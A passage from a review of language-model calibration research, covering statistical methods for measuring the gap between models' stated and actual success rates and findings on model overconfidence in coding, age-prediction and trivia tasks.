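Difficulty has to be measured by something other than the results used to calculate the gap. In the first example, the average stated probability was 80% on the 48 tasks the model solved and 68% on the 52 it failed. If a researcher labelled the failed tasks "hard" and the solved ones "easy", the gap would be +68 points on hard tasks and −20 on easy ones. Even a perfectly calibrated model would seem to overestimate on these "hard" tasks, since its success rate on them is zero by definition.

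Suvarna and colleagues used a benchmark whose difficulty levels are based on another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Michael and colleagues could calculate difficulty exactly, because official life tables give the best achievable chance of guessing an age at death within a given range. If a model has attempted each task many times, a researcher can sort the tasks by difficulty using half the attempts and measure the gap with the other half.

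### Whether the gap could be due to chance

The signed gap is an average of one difference per task, so its standard error follows from the spread of those differences. The first example has 36 differences of −0.1, 24 of 0.9, 12 of −0.5 and 28 of 0.5. Their mean is 0.26 and their standard deviation is 0.48.

standard error = standard deviation of (p − y) / √n = 0.48 / √100 = 0.048

The 95% confidence interval is 0.26 ± 1.96 × 0.048, or about 0.17 to 0.35. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but 100 tasks are too few to distinguish a moderate overestimate from a severe one. Narrowing the interval to ±5 percentage points would take about 350 tasks.

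The variance of the differences equals the Brier score minus the squared gap (0.298 − 0.0676 = 0.2304, the square of 0.48). Readers can therefore calculate the standard error if each task has one attempt and the paper gives the signed gap, the Brier score and the number of tasks.

The standard error has to be calculated from paired differences because each stated probability and outcome belong to the same task. Treating the average report and the success rate as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.054, which is too large here because the model tends to state higher probabilities on tasks it solves. Pairing also helps when comparing two models on the same tasks. In that case, the standard error comes from the spread of the task-by-task differences between the two models' values of p − y.

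A different test assumes that the reports are accurate. The model would then be expected to solve 74 tasks, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.9. It solved 48, which is 6.6 standard deviations below the expected number.

The bootstrap produces an interval without a special formula. A program draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. It does this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works for the gap, the Brier score and AUROC. For the AUROC of 0.644, the interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.74, calculated by DeLong's method, a standard formula that should agree closely with the bootstrap. The model's discrimination is probably better than guessing, but its strength is very uncertain with only 100 tasks.

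### Repeated attempts at one task

If the model attempts each of the 100 tasks 32 times, the 3,200 outcomes are not independent, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result and share one stated probability. Treating them as 3,200 separate tasks would reduce the standard error from 0.048 to 0.0085 and make the estimated gap look much more precise than it is. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, the 31 extra attempts at each task add no information about the average gap.

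The usual formula for the effective number of independent outcomes is

effective number = (n × m) / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of tasks, m is the number of attempts at each, and r is the correlation between the differences p − y from two attempts at the same task. If r is 0.5, the 3,200 outcomes are worth about 194 independent ones, and the standard error is about 0.034. Adding more tasks would help much more than adding more attempts.

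To handle this, Suvarna and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of whole tasks, which kept all the attempts at a task together. A researcher can also average the outcomes for each task and calculate the standard error from one difference per task. If the tasks themselves are related, such as several questions about one reading passage or several bugs in one program, the bootstrap should draw whole passages or programs.

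When a model attempts each task repeatedly, the Brier score also depends on whether predictions are compared with individual outcomes or with the task's success rate. Suvarna and colleagues used individual outcomes, so a correct prediction of 50% on a task that a model solves half the time scores 0.25. The same prediction would score zero if compared with the success rate.

### Why ECE comes out too high in small samples

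Even a perfectly calibrated model's success rate rarely matches its stated probability exactly in every group. Because ECE uses absolute distances, chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model states 5% on ten tasks, 15% on another ten, and so on up to 95%, its ECE on those 100 tasks will be about 0.10 on average, even though its true calibration error is zero. With 1,000 tasks spread the same way, it would still average about 0.03.

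In simulations based on image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues found that the bias is largest for well-calibrated models. When a group's true error is large, chance makes the measured distance sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, and these effects mostly cancel. The ECE of 0.26 in the 100-task example is therefore hardly inflated, but an ECE of 0.05 on 100 tasks may be entirely noise. Roelofs and colleagues also estimated that detecting a calibration error of 2 points takes more than 10,000 samples, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points can be detected reliably.

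Grouping biases ECE downward, because overestimates and underestimates in the same group cancel. In the example with easy and hard tasks, separate groups for 80% and 60% give an ECE of 0.16, but one group for both gives zero. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls this error binning bias and the error from limited data statistical bias. Using more groups reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer tasks in each, which increases the noise.

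Most studies divide the scale into groups of equal width, as Dai and Wang did for their main results. Roelofs and colleagues found that groups with equal numbers of cases were consistently less biased. But a language model may report exactly the same value hundreds of times, and a program would have to split those reports arbitrarily to make the groups equal. When a model uses only a few numbers, it is simpler to make each number its own group.

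Murphy's three parts add up exactly to the Brier score when all the stated probabilities within each group are the same. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe showed in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that groups containing different stated probabilities require two more terms, for the variance of p within groups and its covariance with y. For example, if all 100 tasks of the first example are put in one group, the calibration error becomes 0.0676 and the resolution becomes zero, so the three parts add up to 0.317 instead of 0.298. Adding the variance within the group (0.0384) and subtracting 0.0576, which is twice the covariance, gives the correct total. With a single group, the extended formula is the same as Yates's. In the sea-temperature forecasts they analysed, the three parts exceeded the true score by up to 25% when there were few groups.

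Researchers also disagree about which term the leftover amount should be added to. Stephenson and colleagues add it to resolution, which in this one-group case gives a calibration error of 0.068 and a resolution of 0.019. Siegert's method adds it to calibration error, which gives a calibration error of 0.048 and a resolution of zero. Papers that group their reports should therefore state which method they used.

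Small samples inflate resolution as well as calibration error. If a model's reports have no relation to its results and it succeeds half the time, ten groups of ten tasks will show a resolution of about 0.0225 by chance. That is slightly more than the 0.0216 in the first example, although that example has only two groups, for which chance would produce just 0.0025. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) points out that the standard estimates are biased and proposes a correction. For calibration error, the correction subtracts the amount expected from chance, which lowers the figure in the example from 0.070 to about 0.065.

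### Newer estimators and calibration tests

Roelofs and colleagues proposed another way to reduce the bias. Their method starts with two groups of equal size and increases the number of groups until one with higher confidence no longer has a higher success rate, then uses the last number of groups before that happened. It was the least biased method in their realistic simulations, but subtracting the expected bias worked better for perfectly calibrated models. The method assumes that true success rates never fall as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues justify this by how classifiers are trained, but their argument doesn't directly apply to probabilities that a language model writes as text. For those, a success rate that falls as confidence rises may be a real fault in the reports.

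A calibration test answers a narrower question, which is whether the errors are larger than chance would produce. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test compares the expected and observed numbers of successes and failures in each group:

statistic = Σ [(observed successes − expected)² / expected successes + (observed failures − expected)² / expected failures]

The 90% group should have had 54 successes and 6 failures but had 36 and 24, which adds 60 to the statistic. The 50% group adds 6.4, for a total of 66.4. With two groups and reports that weren't fitted to these results, a calibrated model's total would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time. Unlike a test of the signed gap, this test can detect errors that cancel between groups. However, if a model states 100% and fails even once, the statistic becomes infinite because the expected number of failures is zero. Language models state 100% often enough for this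 to be a practical problem.

In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) divide by the size of each group instead, which avoids the infinity. After correcting for bias, they derive a confidence interval for the squared version of ECE. If the interval includes zero, the data are consistent with a calibrated model. They also found that bootstrap intervals for ECE contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the true error is small. Resampling adds chance variation to data that already contain some, which pushes the recalculated ECE further from zero. The bootstrap doesn't have this problem with the signed gap, because the gap can be negative as well as positive.

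*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates ECE without groups. The method fits a recalibration on some of the tasks and applies it to the others. For each of those other tasks, it counts p − y if the recalibration lowers the report and y − p if the recalibration raises it. The average of these numbers estimates ECE. In the 100-task example, a recalibration that lowered both 90% and 50% would give the average of p − y, which is 0.26. For a calibrated model, the average differs from zero only by chance, whichever way the recalibration moves the reports. A poor recalibration can only make the expected estimate too low, so the method tends to underestimate ECE.

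Berta and colleagues tested the new method on data with known calibration errors, built from the predictions of 176 two-outcome classifiers. Most methods that fit and check on the same data overestimated the ordinary ECE in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. The new method typically recovered 84% of the true error. But the classifiers worked on tabular data and every test set had at least 915 cases, so it is unclear how well the method would do on 89 terminal tasks.

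The method can also split ECE into overconfidence and underconfidence, but these don't always match overestimation and underestimation of success. Berta and colleagues define overconfidence relative to the outcome to which the model assigns the higher probability. Qwen3.5-9B stated an 18% chance of success on mlflow-register and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts, so it overestimated its success. If it usually succeeded at that rate when it stated 18%, their definition would count it as underconfident, because it rated failure as more likely but gave it too low a probability. To measure overestimation, a researcher would have to count every report above the true success rate as too high, including reports below 50%, which the method's mathematics allows.

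## How far models overestimate their success

Most experiments find that language models overestimate their chance of success, by anywhere from almost nothing to 77 percentage points. The largest overestimates occur on long programming tasks that the models usually fail. On easy questions, the overestimate can disappear or become an underestimate, and recent models may also rate their general capability too low.

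### Short programming problems

On the 1,140 Python problems in BigCodeBench, every model that Barkan and colleagues tested predicted more successes than it achieved, even though the prompt included a warning about costly mistakes. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Claude was the only family in which more generally capable models overestimated their success by less.

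Most of the models gave somewhat higher estimates to the problems they could solve, so they discriminated better than chance. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models. All of these results come from models working without hidden reasoning.

### Before and after repairing software

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used much harder tasks, 100 of them drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. Each task requires a model to change an existing codebase, typically by editing about 100 lines across four files. GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

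The estimates came from a second copy of the same model, which had not done the work. Before the attempt, this copy could read the task and the code but couldn't run or change anything. After the attempt, it could also read the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) but still couldn't run tests. In a third version, it was prompted to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate. The table shows the signed gap in percentage points, followed by the AUROC.

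| Model | Success rate | Before the attempt | After the attempt | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | +35 / 0.62 | +39 / 0.58 | +26 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 / 0.53 | +55 / 0.51 | +40 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 / 0.64 | +34 / 0.55 | +20 / 0.64 |

Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success after the attempt but achieved only 22%. Its estimates before the attempt were even higher, averaging 99%. Chance can't explain gaps this large, because the standard errors are only about 4 to 6 points. All nine sets of estimates also had worse Brier scores than if the model had always reported its own overall success rate.

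The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

Surprisingly, all three models' estimates discriminated slightly better between solved and failed tasks when made before the attempt than after it, although the later estimates used more information. In one task, which involved adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model gave an estimate of 45% before the attempt, noting that it might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After reading the patch, the reviewing copy judged its logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the model judge how the code looks instead of how hard the task is.

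There is only weak evidence that models' estimates are better before an attempt than after it. GPT-5.2 Codex's AUROC was 0.62 before the attempt (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterwards (0.46 to 0.70). The intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 also overlap, and none of the three differences is statistically significant. If the two kinds of estimate were equally good, the earlier one would still score higher for all three models about one time in eight, and perhaps more often because the models attempted the same tasks.

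The result also doesn't hold for overestimation. The paper states at one point that estimates after the attempt are less well calibrated, but its figures clearly support this only for GPT-5.2 Codex. Overestimation was smaller after the attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 and much smaller for Gemini 3 Pro.

Combining the two estimates traded calibration against discrimination. When the researchers took the higher of GPT-5.2 Codex's two estimates for each task, its AUROC rose to 0.68, the best of any method, but its gap rose to 44 points, the worst. Taking the lower estimate cut the gap to 29 points and the AUROC to 0.57.

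Asking several models did not protect against error either. Before the attempts, all three models' estimates of their chance of success were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but they were right about only 13% of those tasks.

Favouritism towards their own work can't be the main reason models overrate patches. The researchers had two of the models judge each other's patches on 25 tasks, and both overestimated success regardless of which model wrote the patch. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

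### Estimates during the work

Barkan and colleagues expected estimates to improve as a model became familiar with a task. In their SWE-Bench Verified experiment, five OpenAI models and five Claude models estimated their chance of success after every tool call. If a model finished a task early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward so that every step covered the same tasks.

All ten models overestimated their success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model on these tasks, became much less overconfident. In four of the ten, confidence estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better after submission than after the first tool call.

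The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first, then fell below its starting level. Their estimates rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which separated those tasks from the ones they would fail. Estimates on the failed tasks then rose slowly, and the difference shrank. Several Sonnet models' discrimination improved again when they were asked, after submitting, how likely it was that their changes had fixed the problem.

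Reasoning models did no better than the other models on overconfidence or discrimination, and in some cases did worse. The reasoning models tested were OpenAI's o1, GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 with reasoning turned on.

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, estimates fell as the attempt progressed. A second copy of the model read the record of the attempt when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete.

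| Model | Success rate | Estimate at 25% | Estimate at 50% | Estimate at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% |

By the last of these points, Claude Opus 4.5 was underestimating its success by 10 points, but its estimates had become less useful for deciding which attempts to stop. They fell more on average in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in attempts that failed (38 points), and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. GPT-5.2 Codex's AUROC stayed near 0.53, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

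Several differences between the two experiments could explain the opposite trends. In the first, the model estimated its own chances while working. In the second, a copy of the model made the estimates after reading a record of another agent's progress, and the prompt asked it to consider signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. When the copy read the finished patch instead of the record, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was back up to 61%. The experiments also used different models and benchmarks. A rise or fall in confidence during a task is therefore weak evidence about how the task is going, unless tests of the same set-up have shown that the change differs between successes and failures.

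### Asking the model to look for bugs

Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overestimate by 13 to 15 points compared with an ordinary review of the patch. In one task, a book catalogue's search results left out an identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave the patch, which failed, an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later step would still drop the identifier from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

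Such a prompt could reduce overestimation in two ways. It could help the model detect real faults, which would lower its estimates more for bad patches than for good ones. Or it could lower every estimate by a similar amount, which would add no information about any particular patch.

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so it only made the model more pessimistic. Recalibrating the estimates from ordinary reviews produced a much lower calibration error (an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt), but the recalibrated estimates still barely distinguished successful patches from failed ones.

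The results for the other two models are more promising. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 5 points on successful patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8 and 16. For neither model is the difference between successful and failed patches statistically significant. The extra scrutiny raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, and the three models still overestimated their success by 20 to 40 points.

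### How difficulty changes the gap

The difficulty of the tasks may explain part of the large gap on SWE-bench Pro. Michael and colleagues designed their age-at-death test, LifeEval, to isolate this effect by varying the difficulty while keeping the question the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

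US life tables give the true chance for any guess:

true chance = Σ (chance of surviving to age i × chance of dying at age i)

The sum covers every age i within the allowed distance of the guess. The survival term accounts for the age the person has already reached, and the second term is the chance that someone alive at age i dies at that age. Difficulty is 1 minus the true chance that the best possible guess is right, so it varies almost continuously with age, sex and the allowed distance.

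Ten of the eleven models guessed correctly between 53% and 55% of the time, close to the 56.8% average that the best possible guesses would have achieved. The models' stated probabilities were much less accurate. From the hardest setting to the easiest, the true chance of success rose from 9.6% to 92.0%, but the average stated probability rose only from 34.2% to 80.5%.

The slope in the next table measures how strongly overconfidence rises with difficulty. For a model that guesses about as well as possible, a slope of 0 means its stated probability follows the difficulty, and a slope of 1 means it hardly responds to difficulty. The table covers seven of the eleven models.

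| Model | Type | Stated probability | True chance | Gap (points) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | +26.8 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | +18.5 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | +9.8 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | +5.3 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | +2.8 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | −0.4 | 0.09 |
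| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | −4.2 | 0.33 |

GPT-4o had a smaller average gap than Gemini 2.5 Flash but a much steeper slope. Its overestimates on hard questions and underestimates on easy ones largely cancelled out.

The same pattern appeared across the other tests. The models tended to overestimate their success on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they were right 58.6% of the time. On science questions and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, underestimated their success. Michael and colleagues explain this by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy, so accuracy falls faster than confidence when a task gets harder.

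If that is right, the gap between a model's stated chance of success and its actual success rate can shrink without any improvement in how it judges itself. Suppose a model always states a 75% chance of success. It overestimates by 40 points on a benchmark where it succeeds 35% of the time. If a later version succeeds 90% of the time and still states 75%, it underestimates by 15 points.

Reasoning models did much better than chat models on LifeEval, but not on the software tasks. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated and true chances averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six chat models. The results may differ between tasks because a model can work out roughly how likely a person is to die within a given range of ages, but has no comparable way to calculate whether a patch will pass tests it hasn't seen. The chat models also included small and older ones such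 as Claude Haiku 3, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap on LifeEval. The models may also have seen the life tables in training.

### People and models on the same questions

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared chatbots with people in five studies. The first two concerned future events. In one, 502 people predicted the results of American football games. They expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6%. ChatGPT-3.5's estimate of its own accuracy was 67.1%, and its actual accuracy was 66.4%. For Google's Bard, the figures were 65.7% and 56.7%. In the other study, people expected to name 4.3 of nine Oscar winners and named 3.7. ChatGPT-3.5's estimate was 5.8 and its score was 5.2, while Gemini's average estimate and average score were both 6.1.

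In the other three studies, participants did a few practice items and learned the answers, then estimated their total score before and after the main test. In one study they identified 20 quick sketches, and in another they answered 22 trivia questions. In the last they answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, written so that nobody could look up the answers. Each trivia and university question had two options, so guessing would give about 11 correct answers on the trivia test and 15 on the university test.

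| Test | Participant | Expected before | Actual score | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
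| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's summary from Carnegie Mellon University, states that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. That fits the sketch results but is too broad for the whole study. On the trivia questions, both Claude models' estimates became more accurate after the test, while people's estimates went from nearly correct to below chance. ChatGPT's and Gemini's estimates never improved. Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated its trivia score both before and after the test, so overestimation wasn't universal even among these older models.

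The trivia test also showed that a model can estimate its total score accurately and still fail to discriminate between its right and wrong answers. After the test, Claude Haiku 3.5 overestimated its total by only half a question, but its confidence in individual answers had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated its total by almost seven questions but had a higher AUROC, 0.62.

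Each chatbot took the trivia and university tests 100 times, so its average score on those questions is precise. But the runs used the same small set of questions, and a different set could produce a different gap between predicted and actual scores. Cash and colleagues found that people overestimated their scores on some tests and underestimated them on others.

### Underestimating general capability

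Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent models to estimate their overall capability as a score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one number for comparing models over time. Their estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and Claude Haiku 5.5, from its smallest class of models, gave similar estimates.

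The models also could not identify their own version. Their answers gave the name Claude or ChatGPT, but not whether the model was, for example, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. In ordinary chat products, hidden instructions usually supply the version.

Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write code to test themselves. Their estimates barely changed, and most of the change came from the models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they were released later. Variengien suggests that the self-estimates come more from text about earlier models than from the models' own experience of solving hard tasks in training. The small effect of self-testing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Variengien describes the work as quick experimental results.

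This finding is compatible with the evidence that models overestimate their success on particular tasks, because the two kinds of estimate depend on different information. To estimate its overall ability, a model needs information about which model it is and how it compares with others. Its training text mostly describes older and weaker models, which could lower the estimate. When a model estimates its chance on one task, it can use the task description, which may suggest a plausible solution without revealing the obstacles and so could raise the estimate.

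Suppose a new model solves 60% of the tasks in a benchmark. When asked for its overall success rate, it answers 40%, which is typical of the models described in its training text but 20 points too low for this one. When it is shown the tasks one at a time, its estimated chances of success average 80%, an overestimate of 20 points. The two answers can disagree because the model produces them separately.

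Predicting a score on an index for comparing models is partly a judgment of placement (how a model ranks against others) as well as estimation (how well it performs). Moore and Healy found that people's errors in placement and estimation can go in opposite directions. Asking the same models to predict both their score and their rank on one benchmark would show whether the two errors occur together.

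### Evidence on the newest models

Most of these experiments used models that are now one or more generations old. *ConfidenceBench* covers some newer ones and reports an ECE of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting. ECE doesn't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates its accuracy, but the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE. For these three models, that gap was therefore at most about 9 percentage points on the benchmark's questions. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models.

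A small overestimate on short questions does not guarantee a small one on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 74.5% of the *ConfidenceBench* questions correctly with an ECE of 0.141, so its average overestimate there was at most about 14 points. On SWE-bench Pro, where it succeeded 27% of the time, it overestimated its success by 34 to 37 points without the bug-finding prompt.

Two studies tested more recent models. The audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* found frontier models overconfident. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 mathematical conjectures, state its chance of solving each, and keep only those with a chance of at least 50%. The final analysis included 87 of them. The stated chances were useful for ranking the conjectures but badly wrong as probabilities. The experiment can't show whether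 the model underestimated its chances on the conjectures it excluded. Some of the conjectures also had similar proof strategies, so the results were not fully independent.

None of these studies gives a signed gap for Claude Fable 5.2 on individual tasks with known results. The newest OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models with signed gaps on long programming tasks are GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and all three failed most of the tasks. A newer model could show a smaller gap simply because it solves more of them. To test whether its estimates had improved, researchers would have to compare it with the older models on tasks that are equally hard for each.

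## Comparing confidence with ratings of effort and ability

Effort ratings are not probabilities, so a researcher has to convert them before testing whether they are too optimistic. The result depends partly on the conversion method.

### Turning a rating into a probability

High effort should go with a low chance of success, so the usual conversion reverses the scale and stretches it to run from 0 to 1:

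converted rating = (highest rating − rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

The highest and lowest ratings in this formula can be the ends of the scale in the prompt, 1 and 10, or the most extreme ratings the model actually gave. Suppose a model's effort ratings range from 2 to 10 and average 4, and it succeeds on 70% of its tasks. With the ends of the scale, the average converts to 6/9, or 0.67, which is 3 percentage points below the success rate. With the model's own extremes, it converts to 6/8, or 0.75, which is 5 percentage points above it. The choice of range therefore determines whether this model counts as underestimating or overestimating its success.

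Bhattacharyya and colleagues converted each model's ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest ratings the model actually gave (min-max scaling). A single unusual rating can therefore shift all the others. If a model's confidence ratings run from 7 to 10, a 9 converts to 0.67, but if the model also gives one task a 1, every 9 converts to 0.89.

Gemini 3.0 Flash's self-esteem ratings are probably an extreme case. On the easier tasks they had a calibration error of 0.709, the largest in the study, and a resolution of zero. A model that reported 0% on every task and got 84% of them right would have the same calibration error. Gemini probably gave nearly every task the same rating and a few a higher one, so min-max scaling turned its usual rating into zero.

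For confidence, min-max scaling tends to make overestimation look smaller. If a model sometimes gives a 10 but never a 1, the method lowers all its converted ratings except the 10s. For effort, scaling can raise or lower the ratings, depending on which end of the scale the model avoids. Scaling therefore doesn't explain why confidence looks too high, but it could change the gap for effort by several points.

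Reversing the effort scale is also an assumption. In most of the twelve models, effort ratings fell as ability and confidence ratings rose, but this did not happen in the three smallest. Those three still gave higher effort ratings, on average, to the kinds of standard task they failed more often, so the reversal seems reasonable for them too.

### Recalibration on tasks with known results

A researcher who knows the results of some tasks can use them to find the conversion. A logistic fit, or Platt scaling, assumes a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

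chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

The fitted values of a and b are those that make the observed results most likely. Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of success never rises as effort rises, not that it follows a particular curve. It starts from the success rate at each effort rating and merges neighbouring groups when the one with higher effort has the higher success rate.

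The table applies both methods to an invented model with an average effort rating of 4 and a 70% success rate.

| Effort rating | Tasks | Success rate | Full scale | Min-max | Logistic | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 90% | 89% | 100% | 84% | 90% |
| 4 | 20 | 50% | 67% | 75% | 72% | 55% |
| 6 | 20 | 60% | 44% | 50% | 56% | 55% |
| 10 | 10 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| Average | | 70% | 67% | 75% | 70% | 70% |

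The model did better on tasks rated 6 than on tasks rated 4, so isotonic regression merges the two groups and assigns both the combined success rate, 22 out of 40. The logistic fit, with a = −0.36 and b = 2.39, predicts a different success rate for each of the four ratings, but its prediction for tasks rated 4 is 22 points too high.

Both fits have a signed gap of zero on these 100 tasks, but only because they were fitted to the results of those tasks. A fair test applies the fitted conversion to tasks not used in the fit. Isotonic regression is more likely to do poorly on those when data are scarce. Its estimate of 30% for an effort rating of 10 comes from only ten tasks, and the 95% interval for the true rate is about 11% to 60%. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) warns that the method has no built-in protection against such small groups.

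Neither method is always better. Isotonic regression often reduced ECE most in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematics questions, but the logistic fit was consistently better in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026). The mathematics study found that 50 questions with known answers were enough for a substantial improvement, but conversions fitted on one dataset or model worked unevenly on others.

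### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, recalibrated the confidence that eleven open models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) stated when answering school science questions and questions built around common misconceptions. For each model and question set, Shen fitted the recalibration on 200 questions and tested it on the rest.

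Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models, got 25.5% of the science questions right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.687. The logistic fit cut the ECE to 0.030, but the AUROC was only 0.516. From the corrected reports, a user could learn that the model answers about a quarter of the questions correctly, but almost nothing about which ones.

A simpler method, temperature scaling, reduced the ECE only to 0.262. It has one adjustable number, which can pull a report towards 50% but never past it. If a model always states more than 50% and is right a quarter of the time, its adjusted reports are still at least 25 points too high. The logistic fit has a second number, b, which allows it to move reports past 50%.

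Shen's paper states that both the logistic fit and isotonic regression improved calibration in every case, but both made Qwen2.5-14B's calibration worse on the science questions. Its ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.033 with the logistic fit and to 0.028 with isotonic regression. The model's reports were already so accurate that fitting a correction to 200 questions probably added more noise than it removed.

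Shen also proves that a conversion can't change AUROC if it always gives a higher probability to a higher report, because the tasks stay in the same order. Isotonic regression can change AUROC because it creates ties. In Shen's tests, it reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to 5 on average and to one in the worst cases, which leaves no discrimination.

Recalibration also hardly changes resolution. In the invented example, resolution is 0.046 for the original effort ratings, 0.046 after the logistic fit and 0.045 after isotonic regression. If recalibration works, it brings calibration error close to zero for both effort and confidence, and the uncertainty term of the Brier score is the same for both. The rating with the higher resolution therefore gets the better Brier score, however optimistic it was before the correction.

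The meaning of a recalibrated rating depends on the results it was fitted to. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that one particular answer is right from the chance that the model would answer correctly if it tried again. The two can differ greatly. Among questions that a model got wrong on one attempt, its success rate over many attempts ranged from 0 to 100%. If a researcher fits after-the-fact effort ratings to whether the answers they accompanied were correct, the recalibrated ratings help a user decide whether to accept an answer, but they may be poor estimates of the chance that another attempt will succeed.

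### Seven ratings from twelve models

Researchers had given language models psychological questionnaires before. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, included six questions about self-efficacy, the belief that one can handle a task, which models answered on a scale from 0 to 100. Across the whole benchmark, they found discrepancies between models' self-reports and their behavior. For example, Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire but 5 out of 5 when two other models judged its replies to realistic situations.

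Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead asked models to rate individual tasks with known answers. They took six ratings from cognitive appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate situations, and added a confidence rating. Three of the six concern competence: effort, understanding and ability. The other three concern feelings and motives: pleasantness, self-esteem and whether the task helped the model achieve its goals.

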